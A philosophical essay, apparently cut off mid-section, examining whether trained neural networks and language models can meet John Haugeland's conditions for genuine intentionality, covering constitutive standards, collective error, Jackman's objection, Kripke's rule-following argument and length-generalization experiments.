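# Can trained artificial systems have constitutively intentional representations?

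## What the question asks

Intentionality is the philosophical term for aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs and a book about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987), the reference-book entry that gives these examples, traces the word to the Latin *intendo*, to aim at or extend toward. Intentionality in this sense has no special connection with doing things on purpose. Medieval philosophers coined the term, and Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century, claiming that every mental phenomenon has intentionality and no physical one does. The relation is odd because, unlike sitting on a chair, it does not require its object to exist. People have held beliefs about Poseidon and phlogiston, for example.

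John Haugeland (1945–2010), an American philosopher, held that a state is about an object in the full sense only if the agent whose state it is holds that object to standards that make it the kind of thing it is. The agent must also be able to notice when something violates those standards, and must refuse to accept the violation. Haugeland thought that people can do this and that computers cannot. He formed this view when artificial intelligence meant programs whose rules people had written by hand. Most AI systems now get their behaviour mainly from numbers that an algorithm has adjusted using data or reward. Philosophers have not agreed on whether such a trained system could meet Haugeland's conditions, or on whether aboutness requires them.

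### Aboutness and error

Any account of intentionality has to leave room for mistakes, because the question of how anything can be about anything is in the end a question about being right or wrong. Haugeland makes this point in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview by Haugeland and Pagondiotis. He says we are asking how there can be a difference between being right and being wrong about things, where the difference depends on the things themselves. It would be empty to say that a state had succeeded if it had no way of failing.

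Simple theories of representation have trouble explaining error. Suppose that a state in a frog's brain is about whatever reliably causes it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives an example in which flies usually cause the state, but a bee occasionally does. The theory then implies that the state is about flies-or-bees, so the frog that goes for a bee has made no mistake. Because the theory adds every such cause to the state's content, it can't count any of them as an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

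Besides the possibility of error, Haugeland wanted a difference between getting something wrong and breaking down. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, illustrates this with a flight of twelve steps. Someone who falls because an optical illusion makes them see only ten has misjudged the steps, even though their eyes and nerves are working perfectly. Someone who falls because of arthritis may have seen all twelve. Haugeland also insisted that a whole community could be wrong together. This can't happen with greetings, since whatever everybody takes to be the proper greeting is the proper greeting, but it can happen with the steps, since there are still twelve however many people count ten. *Truth and Rule-Following*, Haugeland's 1998 essay, calls it "a fatal flaw" in an account of objectivity if the account cannot make sense of everyone being consistently wrong, according to the extracts in *Conventionalism,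 Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical discussion of the essay.

### Original, derived and ersatz intentionality

A person's belief that Napoleon was exiled to Elba is about Napoleon, and on the traditional view it doesn't get that aboutness from anything else. This is called original intentionality. Ink marks in a book that express the same thought are also about Napoleon, but only because they form a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about him and want to communicate them. The sentence has derived intentionality (Haugeland's word was "derivative").

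Machines can have the derived kind as well. Dennett and Haugeland describe a soft-drink machine that enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a US quarter. Sometimes a worthless slug triggers the same state, and the owners call that a mistake. If the machine is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as the US quarter, that state registers quarter-balboas instead, and a US quarter counts as a slug. What counts as an error has changed because the owners want something different from the machine, even though nothing inside it has changed.

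Haugeland's third label, ersatz intentionality, is for states that he held only resemble genuinely intentional ones. It fits cases such as a frog that snaps at a pellet flicked past its eyes. It is natural to say that the frog took the pellet for a fly, and saying so helps to predict what it will do next. The frog's state is not derived in the way the drink machine's is, because no owner gave the frog its purposes. Haugeland's own example, which Toribio quotes, is a species of insect-eating bird that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and that avoids yellow ones. A healthy bird in good light rejects a rare harmless yellow butterfly. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that the bird has mistaken it for a poisonous one, because the response cannot mean anything beyond whatever normally sets it off. Toribio thinks that the bird does misrepresent the butterfly without malfunctioning,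 although nobody could hold it answerable for the error. Other philosophers take an animal's standard of correctness from its evolutionary history. Still others, such as Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, explain an animal's dealings with the world without assigning it contents that could be true or false.

*Computationalism* (2011), a review of the collection that contains Haugeland's 2002 essay, points out that the three labels come from two separate divisions. The first, between original and derivative intentionality, concerns where the aboutness comes from. The second, between authentic, ordinary and ersatz intentionality, concerns whether the aboutness is real and, if it is, what kind of responsibility is behind it. Haugeland called both authentic and ordinary intentionality "genuine". A printed sentence can therefore have intentionality that is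 genuine but derivative, while a frog's is ersatz even though it is not derivative.

Philosophers disagree about the distinction between original and derived aboutness. The most promising approach, according to Dennett and Haugeland, treats mental states as representations and denies that their aboutness is original. If that is correct, a machine does not fall short of people merely because its aboutness is derived.

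### Haugeland and his target

Haugeland studied physics as an undergraduate and then earned a doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley, where Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, mentored him. He taught at Pittsburgh for twenty-five years and then at Chicago. Three of his essays are most relevant to this question.

Haugeland's "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) considers what a system would need in order to understand ordinary text. It starts with consistent interpretation, then moves to common sense, a grasp of the situation and finally the reader having something at stake. His remark that computers "don't give a damn" concerns this last requirement. "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) sets out an account of standards, skills and commitment, which *Authentic intentionality* (2002) connects with responsibility. As the review of the collection reconstructs it, the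 2002 argument starts from the premise that genuine intentionality presupposes objective knowledge, meaning beliefs that are true of their objects and not by accident. Scientists get such knowledge by criticising their own procedures, then the norms of their field and, if all else fails, the theory itself. They have to take responsibility for that criticism, and Haugeland concluded that no animal or robot can.

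He based his case on science because it is well studied, and said he expected the same to hold for common-sense knowledge, "perhaps with more work and less clarity". The reviewer does not believe this. The reviewer also raises a smaller objection that bears directly on trained systems: even if human scientists criticise their results out of responsibility, someone might program another kind of scientist to carry out the same criticism.

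Haugeland first had in view the systems he named "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence", or GOFAI, in 1985. Programmers gave such a system symbols, facts written in those symbols, and explicit rules for manipulating them. In the 2006 interview he used an example that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had proposed in 1960 to explain what went wrong. To translate "The box was in the pen", a program has to determine that "pen" means a play pen, since boxes do not fit inside fountain pens. It can store the sizes of all three objects, but it also has to identify size as the relevant fact. Trying every combination of stored facts takes impossibly long, and a preceding sentence about lost microfilm could reverse the answer. Haugeland called the results of a generation of work on this problem "never better than dismal".

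That complaint is out of date, since language models routinely handle such sentences. Haugeland's other complaint does not depend on poor performance. He said in the interview that a person can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run whichever well-formed program has the highest priority. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, argues that the 1979 essay applies even more strongly to statistical systems that pass the tests that GOFAI failed, because passing them does not give a system anything to care about.

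The point about refusal is harder to apply to trained networks. It describes a machine at the level of its code, and in a hand-written program the code contains the rules about boxes and pens. The code that runs a trained network specifies arithmetic and contains no rules about either. The machine has to execute that arithmetic, but this does not determine whether the system will accept or reject an instruction in English or a claim about a box.

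### How training works

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Large language models have billions of parameters or more. Before training, the parameters have random values and the network's output is useless.

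For a language model, training begins with text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for each token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. A loss function then expresses as a single number how badly the prediction did. The usual choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. If "be" got a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. An optimisation algorithm calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter θ and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

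θ_new = θ_old − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this update over text that often runs to trillions of words.

This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant by further adjusting the same parameters, first on selected prompts paired with good responses and then on human rankings of the model's responses, so that the kinds of answer people preferred become more likely. To produce an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and may use other software, developers commonly add reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic check, such as whether the program passes its tests, returns a reward. The algorithm then makes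 the actions in well-rewarded attempts more probable. Some game-playing networks learn entirely from this sort of reward, without any human examples.

Nobody has to write down what a box is, or what could never happen to one, at any stage. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a trained system can have no grasp of such matters because its training rewarded only prediction. The inference confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does, and it overlooks post-training, which has other objectives. They are equally wary of crediting a system with such a grasp because it gets the right answers, since it may be exploiting a superficial pattern in the test and fail when somebody rewords the question. Whether a trained system meets Haugeland's conditions is therefore partly an empirical matter, which requires experiments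 on its behaviour and internal workings.

### Four conditions and a question of ownership

A representation is constitutively intentional if it is about its object because the system that has it meets the following conditions itself. The phrase and the list are a working formulation drawn from Haugeland's essays, not a standard definition.

1. There are standards that things must meet to count as objects of the domain at all, as the rules of chess settle what a rook is, and the system holds the objects to them.
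2. The system has mundane skills: it can recognise the objects of the domain and deal with them.
3. It has constitutive skills, which means that it can tell whether what it has recognised accords with the standards.
4. It has a commitment to the standards. When something violates them it finds the fault and repairs it or, if that fails, gives up the domain.
5. The standards, skills and commitment belong to the system, and not just to the people who build, use or interpret it.

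*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* illustrates the first four with an example. Someone sees a deer across a field, walks closer and sees a cow. Both sightings are exercises of mundane skill, and they do not conflict on their own, since neither rules out an animal that was a deer a minute ago and is a cow now. They conflict only given the standard that deer do not turn into cows, and noticing the conflict takes a constitutive skill. The walker must also be committed to the standard, because dropping it at the first sign of trouble would let them keep both sightings and never admit a mistake. A committed walker has to look again, and several close views of a cow will outweigh one distant view of a deer. Haugeland hoped to escape the disjunction problem this way. On his account, "deer" does not come to mean deer-or-distant-cow, because the walker's other findings, bound together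 by the standard, can show that the first one was wrong.

The fifth item concerns ownership, and a system could appear to satisfy the other four and still fail it. Dennett and Haugeland imagine loading an encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might think a person was answering. But the answers would get their aboutness, and any standard by which they could be wrong, from the people who wrote the encyclopedia and use the machine for their own purposes. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher take up Haugeland's suggestions in a different debate, about whether a mind can extend beyond the body into notebooks and other devices. Their criterion is that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it does with meanings. Applying this criterion to AI also raises the question of whether the system is the network alone or the network together with its software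 and users.

A system that failed the test could still have meaningful states. They could have derived or ersatz intentionality, or count as representations under a less demanding theory.

### Consciousness and useful description

None of the conditions mentions experience. Whether a system has experiences is part of what philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness, which asks why physical processes should come with experience at all. Conscious Entities' *Jochen's Intentional Automata* (2016) ranks intentionality alongside the hard problem in importance but treats it as "quite distinct". But Toribio says that a full-blooded cognitive mistake must be the kind of thing that could figure in a stream of consciousness, and anyone who agrees will suspect that commitment needs experience too. That would take a further argument, because a system could meet or fail the conditions as they stand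 without anyone having settled what it feels.

The question also differs from whether it is useful to describe a system as having beliefs. Dennett's "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It works well on chess programs. Some philosophers base an account of belief on this kind of success. Millière and Buckner, for example, cite a proposal that language models have beliefs and intentions if attributing these gives the most tractable explanation of what they do. Haugeland could accept the predictions and reject the conclusion, because he called states ersatz if treating them as beliefs and desires is merely useful for prediction. Someone who thinks that successful attribution is all there is to having beliefs will reply that ersatz and genuine beliefs don't differ. Haugeland's conditions of standards,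 skills and commitment are his attempt to say how they do.

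## Constitutive rules and standards

Haugeland's constitutive standards build on the older idea that some rules make an activity possible. The philosopher John Searle gave this idea its best-known form in the 1960s. The rule "Drive on the right-hand side of the road" is regulative, because it controls an activity that could go on without it. The rules of chess are constitutive, because chess could not exist without them. People could still push bits of wood around a chequered board, but nobody could castle or give check. Searle held that playing chess is acting in accordance with enough of its rules.

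Lorini and Żełaniec (2018), in *The Background of Constitutive Rules*, report that the Polish legal theorist Czesław Znamierowski described an earlier version of the idea in a 1924 book. His "norms of construction" give acts and objects a new conventional meaning and so allow actions that could not exist without them. One of his examples was the moves of the rook in chess.

Haugeland started from a broader contrast between factual rules, which describe what happens, and governing rules, which determine what ought to happen. Toribio explains it with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down everything that goes in, so the two lists should end up identical. If the detective has written "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and changing the word corrects it.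 If the shopper's list has "butter" on it, changing the word doesn't correct the mistake, because the mistake is in what the shopper did. Constitutive rules are governing rules, like the shopper's list.

Governing rules raise a problem that Wittgenstein made famous. Someone who follows a rule by interpreting a statement of it needs another rule for interpreting that one, and so on without end. Haugeland concluded that people must be able to comply with some rules directly. Skills could make this possible, because a person can exercise them without consulting a rule.

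### Regulations, standards, skills and commitment

In "Truth and Rule-Following", Haugeland divided constitutive rules into four parts. Constitutive regulations apply to players and concern what they may or must do. Constitutive standards apply to everything in the domain, including the pieces, positions and moves. The other two parts are constitutive skills, for telling whether things accord with the standards, and constitutive commitment, which differs from a promise to obey. Henry Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes a passage in which Haugeland contrasts an agreement to play by the rules, where the penalty is rejection by the other players, with an insistent way of playing, where the penalty is "giving up the game".

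A rook shows how the parts differ. Leaving castling aside, the regulation is that a player may move a rook only along a row or column, across any number of empty squares. The standard is that a rook is something that changes its square only by such moves. In ordinary play, following the regulation is enough to meet the standard. But suppose somebody knocks the table while both players are looking away, and a rook slides one square diagonally. No player has broken a regulation, but the rook has changed its square in a way the standard rules out. The players need mundane skills to see which piece it is and where it stands, and a constitutive skill to tell that something is wrong. If they are committed to the standard, they will work out where the rook belongs and put it back or, if they can't, abandon the game.

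The standards of chess therefore include more than its written rules. For instance, pieces have to stay in place between moves, although no rulebook needs to include this requirement.

Haugeland called both mundane and constitutive skills "resilient", meaning that, like the walker's standard about deer and cows, they must not give way at the first sign of trouble. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* also treats resilience as a requirement of genuine rule-following, in an account taken partly from Haugeland.

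Because a rook is whatever meets the standards for rooks, its shape and material do not matter. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, had already made this point about formal systems, which are games in which players manipulate tokens according to exact rules. Two tokens belong to the same type if the same rules apply to both. In some ornamental chess sets each pawn is a different figurine, but all of them are pawns because they have a pawn's moves. In peg solitaire, where the player jumps pegs over one another on a board with holes, marbles would work as well as pegs, and so would much larger objects on a larger board.

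Haugeland also described a game that looks nothing like solitaire but that he regarded as essentially the same game. The player moves thirty-three dominoes between two baskets, three at a time. Each domino corresponds to a hole in the solitaire board, and the basket it is in corresponds to whether the hole has a peg, so every position and move in one game has a counterpart in the other. The Open University's *Formal systems*, a teaching text, makes the same point about a chess knight, which can be a carved horse, a piece of broccoli or a pattern of voltages. Lemelin adds that even mental images can serve as pieces, provided that the same things reliably stand for the same pieces throughout the game.

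### The conceivable and the possible

The standards of chess rule out the displaced rook, yet the players can see it. Haugeland dealt with such cases by separating two senses of "can". Something is conceivable in a domain if the players could recognise it or cope with it if it occurred. It is possible only if it would also accord with the standards. An illegal move, such as sliding a rook diagonally, is conceivable but not possible, and strictly speaking it is not a chess move.

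A whole chess position can be conceivable but impossible, even when each piece is on a square it could legally occupy. For example, a white bishop could be on g1, with white pawns on f2 and h2, the two squares diagonally next to it. Anyone who knows the pieces can easily picture this position, but no game can reach it. White's bishops start on c1 and f1, and because g1 is in the bottom row, a bishop could get there only through f2 or h2. Pawns never move backwards, so the two pawns must have blocked those squares since the game began.

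Haugeland called what is conceivable but not possible the excluded zone. He defined it as "a non-zero extension of the conceivable beyond the possible" that is in fact empty, and he thought every constituted domain needs one. The conceivable must extend beyond the possible because, if players could recognise only what the standards allow, nothing they came across could show that something had gone wrong. Nobody could recognise a round square, so the zone must cover things players would notice, such as a rook on the wrong square. It must also be empty, because if such things turned up all the time, the standards would not hold and there would be no domain.

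The standards rule out most of what people could recognise, but nothing guarantees in advance that the zone of excluded outcomes will stay empty. Chess pieces might start to drift about the board by themselves, and then nobody could play chess with them. Haugeland described a working domain as an achievement because what happens conforms to the standards, although it might not have.

### Greetings and collective error

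Greetings, like dance steps, are what Haugeland called "merely instituted" phenomena. A whole community cannot be wrong about them, because nothing about a greeting beyond what people accept could show that their practice is mistaken.

Chess is a human convention too, so the difference does not depend on who made the rules. If everyone began moving rooks diagonally, they would be playing a different game, and nobody would be wrong. Under the present rules, though, a position either is checkmate or is not. The players, the arbiter and the spectators can all look at the board in the accepted way and judge it to be mate when a bishop could have blocked the check. Someone who studies the game later can show that they were all wrong, because by the standards of chess the verdict of mate is incompatible with the position of the pieces.

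Toribio describes this as a distinction between social propriety and objective correctness. Haugeland believed that accounts of meaning based on social agreement lose the distinction, because on such accounts a person's judgement can be compared only with the judgements of others.

### Whether an unknown system plays chess

Suppose that someone comes across an unfamiliar machine and maintains that it is playing chess. In his 1979 essay on language, Haugeland set out three things that this person would have to do to defend the claim against the suspicion that the machine's moves are random. Lemelin gives them as follows:

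1. Provide systematic criteria for identifying the machine's inputs and outputs.
2. Provide a reliable way of interpreting these as chess moves, such as a manual that translates each unfamiliar output into a familiar move.
3. Have a sceptic sit down and play against it.

The third step is a severe test because the interpretation has to stay the same for the whole game. Whether a move is legal depends on the position, which depends on all the earlier moves. For example, one output can be a certain queen move only if an earlier output was a certain knight move. An arbitrary manual would soon translate some output into nonsense.

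*Semantic engines* gives an example of how few interpretations pass this kind of test. A machine prints strings of the ten digits and five arithmetical signs, such as "=5=1÷" and "84−1×5=", which are gibberish when read in the normal way. There are over a trillion ways of reassigning the fifteen meanings among the fifteen symbols. One of them turns the first string into a false equation, "9÷9=8", and the other outputs come out false as well. Another makes every output true, turning the first string into "1+1=2" and the second into "8−4=3+1". Haugeland argued that an interpretation that succeeds like this is no longer arbitrary. Someone who has it can use what they know about numbers to predict how the machine will complete a string.

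Streetlight's *Reading for Feburary* (2016), an online discussion of Haugeland's essay "Pattern and Being", gives an example of what the test excludes. Someone plans a chess game in their head and declares that their phone makes the next move each time it rings. Every move is legal, but the interpretation doesn't depend on anything about the phone, and any other repeated event would have "played" the same game. A sceptic who played against the phone would soon discover this, because its supposed replies wouldn't depend on the sceptic's moves.

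A machine that passes Haugeland's three tests produces outputs that make consistent sense as chess, but the pieces may still not be objects for it. The manual's author and the sceptic who checked each move supplied the standards of chess, and the tests do not require that the machine can tell a legal position from an illegal one. In *Semantic engines* Haugeland stressed that a machine can produce sensible results without paying "any attention to the interpretation or meaning" of its tokens, so long as its designers have chosen suitable rules. A further test would be to shift one of the machine's rooks while it waits for the sceptic's move. A machine could pass the original three tests and still play on from the new position without flagging the change.

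Lemelin remarks that the sceptic is in effect testing whether the machine can cope with entities of a certain sort. In Haugeland's later terms, success would show at most a mundane skill. Lemelin also notes that the same criteria apply to conversation with a language model, where they amount to something like Alan Turing's imitation game. In that game, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Haugeland treated the chess case as a minimum.

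### From games to science

Haugeland warned that "the use of games as examples is fraught with philosophical peril". People stipulate the standards of chess but not how bodies move. In science, much of the work can be finding out whether an intelligible domain exists at all. Haugeland called this "disclosure" and reserved "discovery" for findings inside a domain people already have, such as that one's rook is indefensible.

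In the online discussion, the contributor Pierre-Normand explains how laws of nature can serve as standards. Judging that an object has a mass of one kilogram means holding it to certain behaviour, including the acceleration that Newton's second law requires when a net force acts on it. An object that had mass but did not respond to forces would be in the excluded zone of Newtonian mechanics. Physicists could recognise such behaviour with their instruments, but would not simply accept it.

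Astronomers have had to decide what to do when observations appear to conflict with their standards. In the nineteenth century they found that Uranus was not following the orbit predicted by Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. Observers found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury's orbit did not fit either, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time closer to the Sun, but nobody ever confirmed one. In 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the discrepancy with a new theory of gravitation. Astronomers did not simply accept the mismatch in either case. They resolved the first by correcting their beliefs about the solar system and the second by replacing the standards, Newton's laws. As Pierre-Normand points out in Streetlight's discussion, they could not have used a general rule to determine beforehand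 which was at fault.

### Jackman's objection

Mercury did not stop being a planet, or turn out never to have been one, when physicists replaced Newton's theory. Jackman argues that Haugeland's account has trouble with cases of this kind. His argument in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* comes down to five premises:

1. Constitutive standards settle what it is to be an object of the domain, so a thing that fails them is not such an object.
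2. When findings seem to violate a standard, the standard is never what they refute. Haugeland wrote that mundane findings can be incompatible with each other but not with a constitutive finding.
3. If the trouble persists, people can give up the domain or alter the skills by which they apply its standards, and Haugeland held that to alter these is "to change the game itself".
4. Standards can therefore turn out to be unworkable, but nobody can discover that they were false.
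5. In inquiry about the world, people do discover that standards were false, and they go on talking about the same objects.

Jackman concludes that Haugeland's account allows for objectivity in what people find within a domain but not in the standards that define it. He compares these standards to the axioms of geometry. Henri Poincaré held that the axioms define words like "point" and "line", so they cannot be wrong within a geometry. Jackman finds this plausible for chess but much less so for the rest of the world.

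Jackman's main example, taken from Hilary Putnam, is the possibility that all cats have always been robots. Being an animal seems to be part of the standard for being a cat. If investigators opened cat after cat and found machinery, Haugeland's account implies that there had never been any cats. Jackman thinks the natural conclusion is that there had been cats all along and people had been wrong about what they were. But this is a judgement about an imaginary case, and Jerrold Katz drew much the same conclusion as Haugeland's account does. Jackman's case from physics is harder to dismiss. Einstein may have thought that physical objects could not act on one another at a distance, yet a physicist can claim to have discovered such action without denying that the objects are physical.

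The objection also applies to beliefs. Haugeland, following Donald Davidson, took rationality to be the standard that mental states must meet to count as beliefs. If an illegal chess move is strictly impossible, by the same reasoning an irrational set of beliefs should be impossible. But people criticise each other for inconsistency every day, and almost everyone holds some beliefs that conflict. Jackman thinks it is not enough to reply that inconsistent beliefs are conceivable but not possible, because people actually have them.

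Haugeland's earlier *Semantic engines* suggests an answer. He argued that an interpreter can make sense of an occasional lapse in consistency, but that wholesale nonsense destroys an interpretation. He listed "a tendency to root out tensions and incompatibilities" as one mark of rationality. If this tendency is the standard, someone with conflicting beliefs can meet it, provided that they are disposed to sort out the conflict when they notice it. But beliefs then no longer resemble chess moves very closely, because the rules of chess don't allow a rook to move diagonally even occasionally.

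For the cats, a defender can appeal to what Haugeland said about revision. He denied that constitutive skills are immune to repair, and said that in empirical inquiry, unlike in games, both kinds of skill may need it. He compared the process to how holists think people revise their beliefs, by trading many considerations off against each other. After discovering the machinery, people would still be able to pick out cats as easily as before, and would still hold them to other standards, such as that a cat does not turn into a dog or vanish when nobody is looking. They would have dropped only the standard that cats are animals. Because so much would have stayed the same, they could reasonably say that these very things had been robots from the start.

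Jackman doubts that Haugeland is entitled to the comparison with holism. He likens the theory to a leaky ship whose crew may rearrange every plank except those at the core, and must change ships if this does not stop the leak. To keep the comparison, a defender of Haugeland would have to give up the claim that altering the constitutive skills always changes the game. Jackman suggests treating the excluded zone as what people take to be impossible. Finding an object there could then show that they had misunderstood the domain, without showing that the domain did not exist.

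This change would preserve much of Haugeland's account. People would still need standards to find their mistakes, and would still have to keep those standards when the first difficulty came up. But to meet his conditions, a person or machine would also have to be able to discover that one of its standards was wrong, and to keep track of the same objects while replacing that standard.

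## Whether a trained network holds standards or only reproduces regularities

A properly checked database of chess games contains no diagonal rook moves, so a network trained on it will hardly ever predict one. Chess players do not make the move either, but they hold the rook to a standard, whereas the network may only have learned which moves usually follow which. The difference should show when a rook does appear to move diagonally. Someone relying on a regularity should treat the move as an exception and expect exceptions slightly more often afterwards, while someone holding a standard concludes that there has been a mistake in what they saw, in the record of the game or on the board. Such events belong to Haugeland's excluded zone, because a player could recognise them but the standards rule them out.

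### Standards drawn from statistics

In 2010 the philosopher Matteo Colombo argued that regularities could explain more about intentionality than Haugeland allowed. Haugeland's view implies that no account of the brain's computations could be enough to explain full intentionality, and Colombo wanted to resist that conclusion. He proposed that the standards determining which objects a creature can represent reflect the statistical structure of the environments in which its sensory systems evolved and developed.

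Shading gives an example of the kind of structure he had in mind. Light nearly always comes from above, and human vision relies on this. People see a picture of a disc that is pale at the top and dark at the bottom as a bump, and as a dent when they turn it upside down. The assumption of overhead light helps determine what a patch of shading can be the shading of, which is part of what a constitutive standard does.

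An obvious objection is that Colombo has changed the meaning of "commitment to standards". A visual system can be tuned to overhead light without holding it as a standard. If a lamp on the floor lights a bump from below, the viewer may see a dent without anything in the visual system registering an error. Haugeland likewise would not say that his insect-eating bird makes mistakes about yellow butterflies, however well its habits matched the statistics of its surroundings.

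Colombo answered by introducing the notion of "florid, self-conscious representing". "Florid" is Dennett's term for the deliberate use of representations by someone who knows that they are representations, as when people draw maps or write out proofs. Someone who can do this can also ask whether a map, or their own first impression of a bump, is correct, and look for the lamp to check. On this reading, sensory statistics play a smaller role, supplying a stock of objects that deliberate representing then allows someone to hold to a standard. This fits Colombo's description of his account as only the beginning of an account of enabling conditions.

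The claim about statistics applies to every trained network, because training makes a network's parameters reflect the statistics of data. If that were enough for holding standards, even a network that had learned only how often each letter occurs in English would hold them. Whether a network holds standards must therefore depend mainly on whether it represents deliberately, and few networks do. A network that outputs only board-game moves has no way to examine its own representations. Language models are better candidates because they produce text that examines and corrects their earlier text, but showing that this is self-conscious in Colombo's sense would take a further argument.

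His proposal also works only if the environment's statistics determine one standard rather than another. A famous argument about rules suggests that no finite set of examples can do that.

### Which rule a network follows

The argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, quus:

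x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but questions which function the person's word stood for, and so what makes 125 the answer they ought to give.

Even if the person was disposed to say "125" all along, that doesn't settle what they meant, because people also have dispositions to make mistakes. If someone who regularly forgets to carry meant whatever function matched their dispositions, their wrong sums would count as right. Kripke's own solution was that an answer is correct if it survives a community's practice of correction. Haugeland could not accept this, because he wanted to allow that a whole community could be wrong.

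Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. Many functions fit any finite body of data but differ on inputs outside it. A network's dispositions are easier to discover than a person's, since anyone can run it on 68 + 57 and read the output. It is harder to say whether the output is an error. If the network returns 5, its parameters are consistent both with following plus badly and with following quus perfectly. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar point with the example of a visitor who walks silently through a cemetery. The visitor may be following a rule of reverence, or may have a sore throat and not know the rule.

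Barman and colleagues found that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from the literature extended the range, some considerably, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it. The researchers also gave existing models an explicit procedure for adding digit by digit and asked for every intermediate step. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Even at five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the steps, so a right answer was poor evidence that the model had applied the stated procedure.

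These results do not show that language models in general lack rules. Stronger models exist, and people also slip when adding 35-digit numbers by hand. But a person who slips will usually accept correction, because they were trying to add. Accuracy scores do not show whether anything similar is true of a model.

He and Wu (2026) argue in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* that finite experience can settle the rule for some learners, depending on what information their next step uses. A coordinate, in their terms, is a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a symbol's position in a string. A coincidence is whether two things are the same, which has only two possible answers however long the input is. Any learner whose answers depend on a coordinate has a possible twin that behaves identically on every input up to the training length but differently on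 some longer one. The twin's answers differ only where the coordinate takes a value that never came up in training. Quus is such a twin. If a learner's steps depend only on coincidences and on a limited stock of symbols and internal states, it can meet only a limited number of situations. For these learners, there is an input size such that any learner that is right on all inputs up to that size is also right on every longer input its memory can hold.

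A learner could repeat a string backwards by storing each symbol under its position, but then training on strings of 40 symbols wouldn't teach it how to handle position 41. Alternatively, it could move a counter up while reading the string and down while producing the output, and at each step look up what it received when the counter was last at its current position. It never uses the counter's actual value. This learner faces only eight different situations, and strings of two symbols are enough to produce them all. He and Wu built a memory of this kind from repeating cycles and trained only the part that controls it. After training on strings of at most five symbols, and with larger cycles put in, the machine reversed a string of a million symbols without error. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reversed strings of 40 symbols perfectly but performed at chance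 by length 50.

This is a real advance on the old debate. Philosophers who rely on dispositions often say that a person would add correctly if they had unlimited memory, and Kripke replied that nobody can tell what such an enlarged brain would do. He and Wu could enlarge the memory and find out. Their machine still has a limit, though. If its cycles can tell apart L moments, then on a random string of n bits, with n greater than L, the proportion it gets right is

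(L + ½(n − L)) / n

which comes to three-quarters when the string is twice as long as the limit. He and Wu call this failing to reverse the string. A sceptic can call it succeeding at another function, one that agrees with reversal up to L. The theorem settles what the machine will do. The reason for calling its output beyond L a mistake is that its builders wanted it to reverse strings, and Haugeland would ask for a system that could find the fault itself.

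### Rules supplied and rules learned

DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero allow a comparison between a system that is given the rules and one that has to learn them. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but its designers supplied a simulator that applied the rules. Its successor MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had to plan without a simulator. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

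MuZero's model has three parts. A representation function h turns the observed positions into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function g takes a hidden state s and a possible move a, and returns a reward r and the next hidden state. A prediction function f estimates from a hidden state which moves are promising, p, and who will win, v:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

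pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Here o stands for an observation and k counts the moves the program has looked ahead. Training adjusts all three functions to make the predicted moves, results and rewards accurate. Nothing requires the hidden state to correspond to a board. To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations with g and f, running 800 simulations for each move in the board games.

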